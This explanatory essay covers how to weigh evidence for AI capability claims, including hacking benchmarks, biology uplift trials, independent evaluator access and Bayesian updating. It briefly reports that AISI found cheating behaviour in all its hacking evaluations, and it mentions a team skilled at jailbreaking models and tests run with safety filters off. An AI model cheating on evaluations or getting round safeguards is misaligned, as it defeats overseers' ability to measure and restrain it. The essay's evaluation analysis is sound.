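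Two direct comparisons exist, both on private tests. XBOW, a security company with early access, found Mythos "substantially better than prior models" at spotting possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code. Mythos beat GPT-5.5 when both had only the code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* treats this as good evidence of an advantage in finding flaws. Epoch AI was less sure what the benchmark measured because it could not confirm the details with XBOW.

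In the other test, Anthropic had its models look for flaws in open-source programs and trigger a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. These figures suggest that Mythos Preview has a real but moderate advantage. Triggering a crash already requires some skill at exploiting flaws.

To tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the spending, testers would have to run Mythos and an older model on the same code, with the same scaffold and budget. The same experts would then have to check the flaws each model reported, without knowing which model had reported them. An old version of a program would be good test code if its flaws were discovered only after both models had been trained, because the testers could then count the flaws each model missed.

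### What AISLE showed its small models

The most popular argument against Mythos came from AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download, on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, and a second partly explained it.

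But Fort gave the models the faulty function and some background, so they did not have to search for it, and the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw pointed to the relevant part of the code's behaviour. Mythos had started with a whole program and a general request to find a flaw. Fort says this clearly in the post and calls the results an upper bound on what the small models would achieve by themselves, but many people who cited the post left that out.

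The FreeBSD test also had a ceiling effect. All eight models passed, so it couldn't rank them, and it would not have ranked Mythos against them either. The OpenBSD test, which most of the models failed, separated them much better.

A reader of the post, Chase Brower, then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this with seven models and published the results. The models reported a flaw in all 20 runs on the faulty code, but correctly called the repaired code safe in only six of 19 runs. Three models were wrong in every run on the repaired code, so their record was the same as that of a program that always reports a flaw. Only one model was right every time on both versions.

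Semgrep, another security company, made the task more realistic. It gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the right file, but no hints about what to look for. None of them found either flaw in any trial, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep named the function. These results contradict the idea that any model could have found the flaws, but they don't measure Mythos's lead. The models' scores were too low to show how far behind they were, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts Mythos needed. Anthropic had also picked the two flaws because Mythos had found them, and a fair comparison would include flaws that other systems found and Mythos missed.

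AISLE answered the main objection in *System Over Model*, which describes a simple scaffold that scans an entire codebase without being told where to look. The scaffold repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with a very small model, and found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is much better evidence that cheap models can find real flaws. AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

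In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that the company "undoubtedly" matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. The claim is based on public records of who found what, which, like Epoch AI's count, leave out how much searching each side did.

AISI offers a fairer comparison for open models in general, because it gave open and closed models the same tests. According to AISI, two leading open models in mid-2026 performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The two open models were large, unlike most of the ones AISLE used.

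### The curl scan

Sceptics also cite curl, a small program for transferring data that runs on more than twenty billion devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), let someone with access to Mythos scan the code with it. Mythos reported five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI's review counts four false alarms.) Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

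Stenberg cautioned that curl is a single program and that the earlier tools had found the easy bugs first. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos could find.

Later events make a different explanation more likely. In June curl's developers fixed 18 security flaws in one release, more than ever before, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes the fixes to a community effort after the Mythos scan. AISLE found six of the 18 flaws, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). In the autumn, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced 22 more for the October release, one of them rather significant.

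There was still plenty to find in May, and Mythos missed most of it. This is some evidence against the idea that the model can simply be pointed at a program and will find whatever is there. It is weaker evidence about how Mythos compares with other tools, because Mythos apparently had one scan of unknown cost, while many people using many tools produced the later finds. A reader commenting on the post asked Stenberg to run Mythos on an older version of curl, where its results could be compared with those of the earlier tools, but Stenberg left that to others.

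### Counting the false alarms

A test that counts only the flaws a model finds leaves out much of the work involved in using it, because someone has to check every report. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them are faulty. One model flags all 10, along with 10% of the safe functions, which makes 1,009 reports, about 1% of them real. A second model flags 8 of the faulty functions and 0.1% of the safe ones, which makes 18 reports, 8 of them real. If each report takes an hour to check, users spend about 100 hours per real flaw with the first model and just over two with the second. A benchmark that ignored false alarms would still rank the first model higher.

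Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lies in telling real flaws from false alarms. It suggests that a model that is good at writing exploits can use them to test whether a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, reported few false alarms. In the curl scan, hardly any of the roughly twenty ordinary bugs Mythos listed were false alarms, but three of its five supposed security flaws were.

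Mythos may well be much better than earlier models at finding flaws, but the public evidence does not establish it. Whether it is better matters less to people who run computer systems. As Wiblin argues, their response should depend on what AI can now do, whether with a new model or through more searching with old ones. Wiblin also withdrew an earlier description of Mythos as able to break into "almost any computer on Earth", because Anthropic had not published enough to confirm it.

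### A new test at its ceiling

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models. It has since built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth run stopped by an unrelated technical fault.

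Zero Energy therefore separates the Astra models from Sol about as clearly as a test can, but it cannot separate the two Astra models from each other. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would pass 12 runs in a row about 5% of the time, so one Astra model could be noticeably less reliable than the other without the difference appearing in these results.

The result is also weak evidence about attacks on real companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so people using the public versions would not get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI's earlier ranges had a similar gap, since they did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off alarms. Cheating may also be a problem at the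 top of the scale, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its hacking evaluations.

None of this makes the result reassuring. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in response that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Testers can still learn more from a saturated range by comparing time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9. If another model also succeeds every time but costs ten times as much, the difference matters to an attacker targeting a thousand networks. AISI could also add defenders who detect and stop the intrusion, as it said in April it planned to do. To measure how much such a model helps human attackers, testers would need a control group of people working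 without it.

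## Adding a control group: AI help with dangerous biology

The seventh check applies to claims that AI helps people do something. Someone who succeeds with a chatbot might also have succeeded with a search engine, so testers need a control group of similar people who have the internet but no AI. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have.

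*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some researchers use "uplift" to mean any improvement in performance, while others mean only improvements that may add to a risk. The guidelines recommend naming the AI system, the people, the outcome and the alternative instead. For example, "The model gives novices biological uplift" would become "Access to this model raises the share of untrained adults who complete a certain laboratory task within eight weeks, compared with internet access alone."

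### Demonstrations without a control group

In a 2023 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific training investigated whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, report that within an hour the chatbots had named four possible pathogens and given advice on obtaining them. They concluded that as soon as someone credibly identified an agent capable of causing a pandemic, language models would make it widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

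The answers were troubling, but no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise can't establish how much the chatbots added. The students also did not test the advice in a laboratory. The exercise is good evidence that chatbots would discuss the subject, but very weak evidence of uplift.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the early studies as immature. It argues that a confident answer on whether AI raises biological risk requires a sound theory of how it could do so and a robust way to test that theory.

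### Who gets the AI, and what counts as success

If volunteers could choose whether to use AI, the most capable or determined people might all choose it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits nobody has measured, so a gap in their final results must come from the AI or from chance.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. The cheapest methods are to ask participants questions with known answers or to have experts score a written plan. But a plan that impresses experts can still fail when someone who has never worked in a laboratory tries to carry it out. Success in a laboratory is much closer to what people fear, but testing it takes months and requires harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms. Researchers should register their chosen outcome in advance so that they cannot pick the most striking of several results afterwards. The people who score it should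 not know which participants had AI.

The first two controlled studies came out in early 2024, and both assessed written work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts scored each plan's viability on a nine-point scale.

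According to AI CERTs, a certification company that summarised the results, the plans made with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Each team counts as one result, however many hours its members worked, so the comparison rests on about twelve results. Working back from the p-value gives a 95% interval of very roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. The models of 2023 did not turn bad plans into excellent ones, but a moderate benefit was still possible. A team with experience in jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) wrote the highest-scoring plan. This suggests that the other teams may not have got everything the models could offer, though one team is weak evidence.

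OpenAI avoided this problem by supplying a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Its trial had 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. Some participants had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) calls this "at most a mild uplift" and says it is not large enough to be conclusive.

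### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run several trials of its own models since then. In March 2025 it reported that novices wrote somewhat better plans with its model than without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In a later trial, experts using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as experts with only the internet.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes a trial with 33 biologists. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks for their plans, and those without it earned 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

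The ratio in the Mythos trial is 0.64/0.37, or 1.73, compared with 1.97 for the older model. The lower ratio does not mean that the newer model helped less, because the tasks were different and a ratio depends heavily on how well people do without AI. The highest possible score is 1, so no model could have produced a ratio above 1/0.37, or 2.7, in this trial. A company that treated only a fivefold uplift as dangerous would never classify a model as dangerous using a test like this one. Reports should therefore give both groups' scores as well as the ratio.

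### The largest laboratory trial

By early 2025, AI seemed to have overtaken experts on written questions. In reflections published by METR (2026), a senior author of the trial described below recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

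Every participant first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their computers. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

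| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

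The group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome, but only nine people finished, so the result could easily have been different. If three more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.4.

The trial was large enough to detect the difference the researchers had expected, between a success rate of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. But the tasks were much harder than expected. At the success rate observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

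The result for growing cells looks better for AI, especially among regular attenders. However, excluding dropouts weakens the protection of random assignment, because AI may have affected who stayed. The p-values are also one-sided, so they count only chance results in AI's favour. A two-sided test would give about 0.05 for the regular attenders, and the researchers tested several tasks, which makes a chance finding more likely.

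Partial progress also hints that AI helped. The tasks break down into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. This is much weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because the same people attempted all the steps and had to pass the early ones to reach the later ones. A statistical model that allows for differences between participants estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

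The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little. Hong and colleagues added the analysis that produced the 1.42 estimate after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The estimate still makes a very large average benefit unlikely, at least for these people, models and tasks. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants and provided much weaker evidence.

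### Why the benchmarks predicted more

Another trial shows how much the choice of outcome matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer questions from eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

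The novices still did worse than the models alone. A high score is weak evidence of someone's own ability if they can copy correct answers from a chatbot, but the novices apparently did not always know which answers to copy. Recognizing wrong answers probably matters more in a laboratory. The models often gave Active Site's participants wrong genetic sequences and suggested unsuitable materials, and the participants could not tell. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

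Larger paper-based trials are possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of an unreleased model across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. More than 2,000 people registered, and the study ended with 527 usable teams divided among four fields and three groups. Each group averaged about 44 teams per field, so a pass-or-fail result in biology alone would still be uncertain.

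### When a weak test becomes a claim of safety

The risk discussed so far is seeing uplift where there is none. The opposite error is to conclude that a model is safe because a test found no significant difference, when the test would probably have missed an uplift.

Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed at a task without AI and 15 of 50 succeed with it. The gap is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is

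√(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 points.

The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 8.6, or about −7 to +27 points. It includes zero, so a company could truthfully say that it found no statistically significant uplift. It also includes 20 points, which would mean that AI doubles the success rate. The observed gap is halfway between zero and 20, so it is nearly as probable under one as under the other. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the trial doesn't show whether the AI is dangerous or safe.

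A trial this small could hardly have shown either. With 50 people in each group, a rise from 20% had to reach about 45% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, the company would need about 290 people in each group.

To support a safety claim, the company has to say beforehand how much uplift would be dangerous and then show that the whole interval lies below that level. If it chose 15 points, this result would fail the test because the interval extends to 27. Even if the AI made no difference, the company would need about 110 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing.

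The limit is hard to set because success at a laboratory task is a long way from an actual attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt to connect the two. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. By that standard, the trial was informative about the models it tested, because its intervals end at 2.62, well below five.

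But the people in a trial may get less out of a model than a determined attacker would. In Active Site's AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model, although the work depended on seeing whether cells were healthy. The people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped, though training in how to question the models might have. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

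Trial results also go out of date quickly. Most of the models in Active Site's trial dated from the first half of 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, companies had released better models. An old trial cannot support a safety claim about a new model unless someone shows that the new model is no more helpful than the ones tested.

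The choice of participants also limits the conclusion. A novice has to learn everything, while a trained biologist may need help with only one difficult step and can recognise a wrong answer. Experts may therefore become dangerous with AI before novices do, and a trial with novices would not show this.

### What companies' reports leave out

Companies usually test new models with benchmarks, which are quicker than human trials, and publish the results in a system card. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explain why their results mean that a model is not too dangerous, especially in biology and hacking, even though the models often appear to do well on the tests. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies failed to bring out their models'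 full abilities and published too little for outsiders to tell how much this affected the results.

OpenAI's report on o3 illustrates the first problem. The company said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. One of its four biology tests was close to saturation, and on the other three the model matched or beat human experts. These scores give no reason to think o3 was safe, but they do not show that it was dangerous either, since Active Site later found that a set of models including o3 provided little benefit in the laboratory. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

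Benchmarks can help rule out danger only when a model does badly on them. If it cannot answer basic questions even with good prompting and tools, it probably cannot teach a novice much. Once a model beats the experts, its score is no longer evidence that it is safe, and the company needs a human trial or some other argument, such as one based on strong safeguards.

OpenAI says it is not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. This justifies precautions, but it is not evidence of safety. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Although this explains why some details are missing, a company can still state what result it would have considered dangerous.

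McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It lists 28 criteria in six categories for reports on chemical and biological tests, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025. The paper notes that several developers already give many of the details to selected organisations, such as government AI safety institutes, but that fuller publication would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

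The first version of STREAM focuses on benchmarks. For human trials, researchers can follow CONSORT, the standard for reporting medical trials, as Hong and colleagues did. Neither standard makes a weak test stronger. A company could report a trial of 50 people per group perfectly and still have shown nothing about safety, although the reporting would make this much easier for readers to notice.

### What embedded evaluators can check

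Readers also need to know who tested the models and what access they had. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the models.

In autumn 2026 the two leading American AI companies began to let outsiders work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which has less access and narrower rights to publish. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

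Depending on the terms, people with this kind of access may be able to check things that readers of a system card cannot, such as whether the company reported every test or only the reassuring ones, whether it tested the version it released, and whether better prompting would have raised the scores. They can also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

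OpenAI's programme will not answer the question about biology, at least at first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that the initial assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo Research will look for models that work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Even with access to a company's files, an evaluator who wants to measure uplift needs a control group, and has to recruit people and wait for them to do the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, which is shorter than Active Site's trial.

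The terms limit what evaluators can learn and publish. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

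METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that, under Anthropic's arrangement, it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe what was missing. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the full text. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, conceded in a letter of 4 December that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". For now, readers have to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

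### Wording an inconclusive result

An evaluator whose trial cannot tell uplift from no uplift should say so, and should say how large an effect the trial could have detected. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an unrelated experiment on whether chatbots change people's values, sets a good example by giving the smallest effect it could reliably detect next to every result that was not significant. For the trial of 100 people above, an honest summary might read:

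> We randomly assigned 100 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and this model. Ten of 50 succeeded without the model and 15 of 50 with it, a difference of 10 percentage points (95% interval −7 to +27). We had said beforehand that a rise of 15 points would be dangerous. The trial neither shows that the model helps novices nor rules out a dangerous amount of help. It could reliably detect only a rise of about 25 points or more. Participants had four hours of training and used the March version of the model without safety filters. We did not test experts or later versions.

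## How far a forecast should move

The checks show how strong a piece of evidence is, but a forecaster also has to decide how much to change a probability because of it. The usual method starts from the prior, which is the probability the forecaster gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and works with odds. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The rule is

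new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a start-up announces that its agent is better than existing ones, and a forecaster gives such claims a prior of 10%. The start-up shows a video of the agent finishing a task. The start-up had a 90% chance of getting such a video if the agent is better and a 75% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.75, or 1.2. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1.2:9, which is a probability of about 12%.

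Now suppose the agent beats a well-tuned rival on new tasks at a matched budget. It might have a 90% chance of doing so if it is better and a 9% chance if it isn't. The result is then 10 times as likely if the agent is better, so the odds that it is better rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%.

| Prior | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
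| 1% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 9% |
| 10% | 12% | 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 91% |

In this example, a better agent is as likely to pass one test as the other, so the comparison is stronger evidence only because a mediocre agent would probably fail it. People who watch an impressive video tend to notice how well it fits the claim and forget to ask how often a mediocre agent would produce one too.

### Severe tests

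The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around this neglected number. In *Severe Testing* (2026), she argues that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would very probably have done worse on the test had it been false. In the example, the video had a 25% chance of exposing a false claim and the comparison had a 91% chance, so only the comparison was a severe test.

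Mayo objects to replacing severity with a likelihood ratio, partly because a ratio compares only two explanations, and both may be wrong. If somebody sees one white swan, the ratio infinitely favors the theory that 90% of swans are white over the theory that all swans are black. But the sighting has hardly tested the 90% figure, because a white swan would also be unsurprising if only 30% were white.

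Attribution claims often have this weakness. A score of 90% may be far more probable if a new planning module works than if the laboratory was lucky, but just as probable if the underlying language model improved instead. A forecaster therefore has to count every way the claim could be false, including a stronger language model, when estimating the denominator of the ratio.

Mayo also objects that the ratio stays the same no matter how the researchers selected their data. A forecaster can deal with much of this problem by treating the announcement itself as the evidence and asking how likely the company was to find something this good to announce.

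A claim can be highly probable without having been tested well. Mayo's talk *Severe Testing* (2019) treats high probability and good testing as separate goals. For example, most people would give a very high probability to the claim that next year's best model will beat this year's, although nobody can test it yet.

### Evidence chosen by an interested party

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, discusses a "clever arguer" whom somebody has hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer makes only true statements but leaves out whatever would hurt the sale. The essay then gives a simpler example. A coin is biased to land heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely. Somebody tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. What this shows about the coin depends on how the speaker chose which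 tosses to report:

| The speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Chose those three tosses before seeing any results | 8 | 89% |
| Looked at all ten and mentioned three that were heads | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reported every toss that came up heads | 1/16 | 6% |

A company can run ten benchmarks and advertise only the three it wins. All three results are true, but a company with no general advantage would often have won three too.

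Yudkowsky adds in a comment that the listener's probability should rise with each good point the arguer makes, then drop when the arguer stops, because the listener now knows there are no more. Similarly, a reader who reaches the end of a long launch post without finding a comparison with a rival should lower their probability that the product has an advantage over it.

The essay also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore evidence one dislikes. If boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, a blue stamp is still evidence of a diamond after a salesman points it out.

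Economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot lie about them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer does best to assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

For example, suppose everyone knows that five companies have each compared their product with the best rival, and that the products are 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% better, but buyers don't know which is which. If all five companies stay silent, buyers assume each product has the average advantage of 20%, so the companies with 30% and 40% gain by publishing. The three companies still silent average 10%, so the one with 20% publishes too. The last two average 5%, so the one with 10% publishes, leaving only the company with no advantage, which has nothing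 to gain by publishing.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a company shows five of its twenty benchmark results, readers should assume that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of the five.

### When the comparison is missing

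Real announcements rarely meet Milgrom's conditions exactly, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. Suppose developers with a real advantage publish a fair comparison 80% of the time and developers without one do so 30% of the time. The comparison is missing 20% of the time when the advantage is real and 70% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29, so a missing comparison lowers the probability of a real advantage from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 3% (odds of 2 to 63).

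A forecaster has to be careful not to count the missing comparison twice. If the 10% prior came from how often similar announcements proved true, and most of those also lacked a comparison, the prior already includes the effect of lacking one.

A missing comparison is weak evidence against an advantage when developers who have one would also stay silent. A secretive laboratory might publish comparisons 10% of the time when it has an advantage and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 90/95, which lowers the probability of an advantage only from 10% to 9.5%. Secrecy is common in AI because a detailed comparison can show competitors how a method works.

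Some developers omit a comparison for innocent reasons. They may be unable to run the rival system or publish the results. Nobody outside Google could run AlphaEvolve, and licences for commercial chip-layout tools forbid publishing comparisons. Extropic could not have measured the energy use of a chip it had not built. A laboratory may also announce a result within days and run the comparison later, so a missing comparison should count more against the claim after a year than on the first day.

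A strong reputation can also make disclosure unnecessary. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them. A leading AI company may feel no need to prove itself against a start-up, so its silence would be a weak reason to change a forecast.

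### Several announcements on one benchmark

A single flaw can explain several announcements, but forecasters often treat each one as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose someone doubts that AI can do a certain kind of legal work. If it can, all five leading models will score well on a benchmark of that work. If it can't, there is still a one-in-three chance that all five will score well, because the answers may have leaked onto the internet.

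The first high score has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 10% prior to 25%. In this example the other four scores add nothing, because the five models learned from much the same internet text and will all score well whether the answers leaked or AI can do the work. Treating the five scores as independent would give a ratio of 3⁵, or 243, and a mistaken probability of 96%. A high score on a second benchmark with newly written questions could raise the probability from 25% to 50%.

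Real models differ more than this, so further scores usually add a little evidence. They also show that several companies have reached the same level, which matters to anyone forecasting competition or the spread of a dangerous ability. But a flaw in the test affects every score. For example, at least two 2025 papers on training models to reason used the same Qwen model and tested it on MATH-500. The model could complete many of the MATH-500 problems from memory.

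### Failed demonstrations and the record of discounting

A failed demonstration can be strong evidence against the product shown but very weak evidence about the field. If AI agents are on course to do a day's programming work within two years, perhaps 80% of today's demonstrations would still disappoint, because most products are at an early stage and some companies are careless. If they are not on course, perhaps 90% would disappoint. The likelihood ratio of one failure is therefore 80/90, which lowers a forecast of 50% to about 47%.

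Agents disappointed many people in 2024, when programmers pointed out flaws in the first videos of Devin, but they were soon able to do much longer tasks. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this length was 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled about every three and a half months over that period. By late 2026, agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

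People who discounted the early announcements were often right about the products. Those who also concluded that useful agents were many years away were wrong, because they treated a product's failure as strong evidence against the whole technology. It would have been strong evidence only if agents on course to succeed would almost never have failed in 2024.

Even forecasters who expected fast progress have revised their dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's dates became slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November.

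If a forecast already includes everything its author knows, nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. Three moves in the same direction therefore suggest that the author was revising the forecast too slowly. This is weak evidence, because three revisions that are each equally likely to go either way will all go the same way a quarter of the time.

### Evidence that merits a large update

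The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This comparison avoids most of the faults in the earlier cases. The baseline is the work of paid professionals, and the tasks are close to what people want to know about. The index could also expose a false claim in 2025, when agents that did well on many other tests failed it. A score of 41% is far enough from both ends of the scale to separate strong systems from weak ones. Chance cannot explain the rise, because the standard error at 41% would be about 5 points even with only 100 projects.

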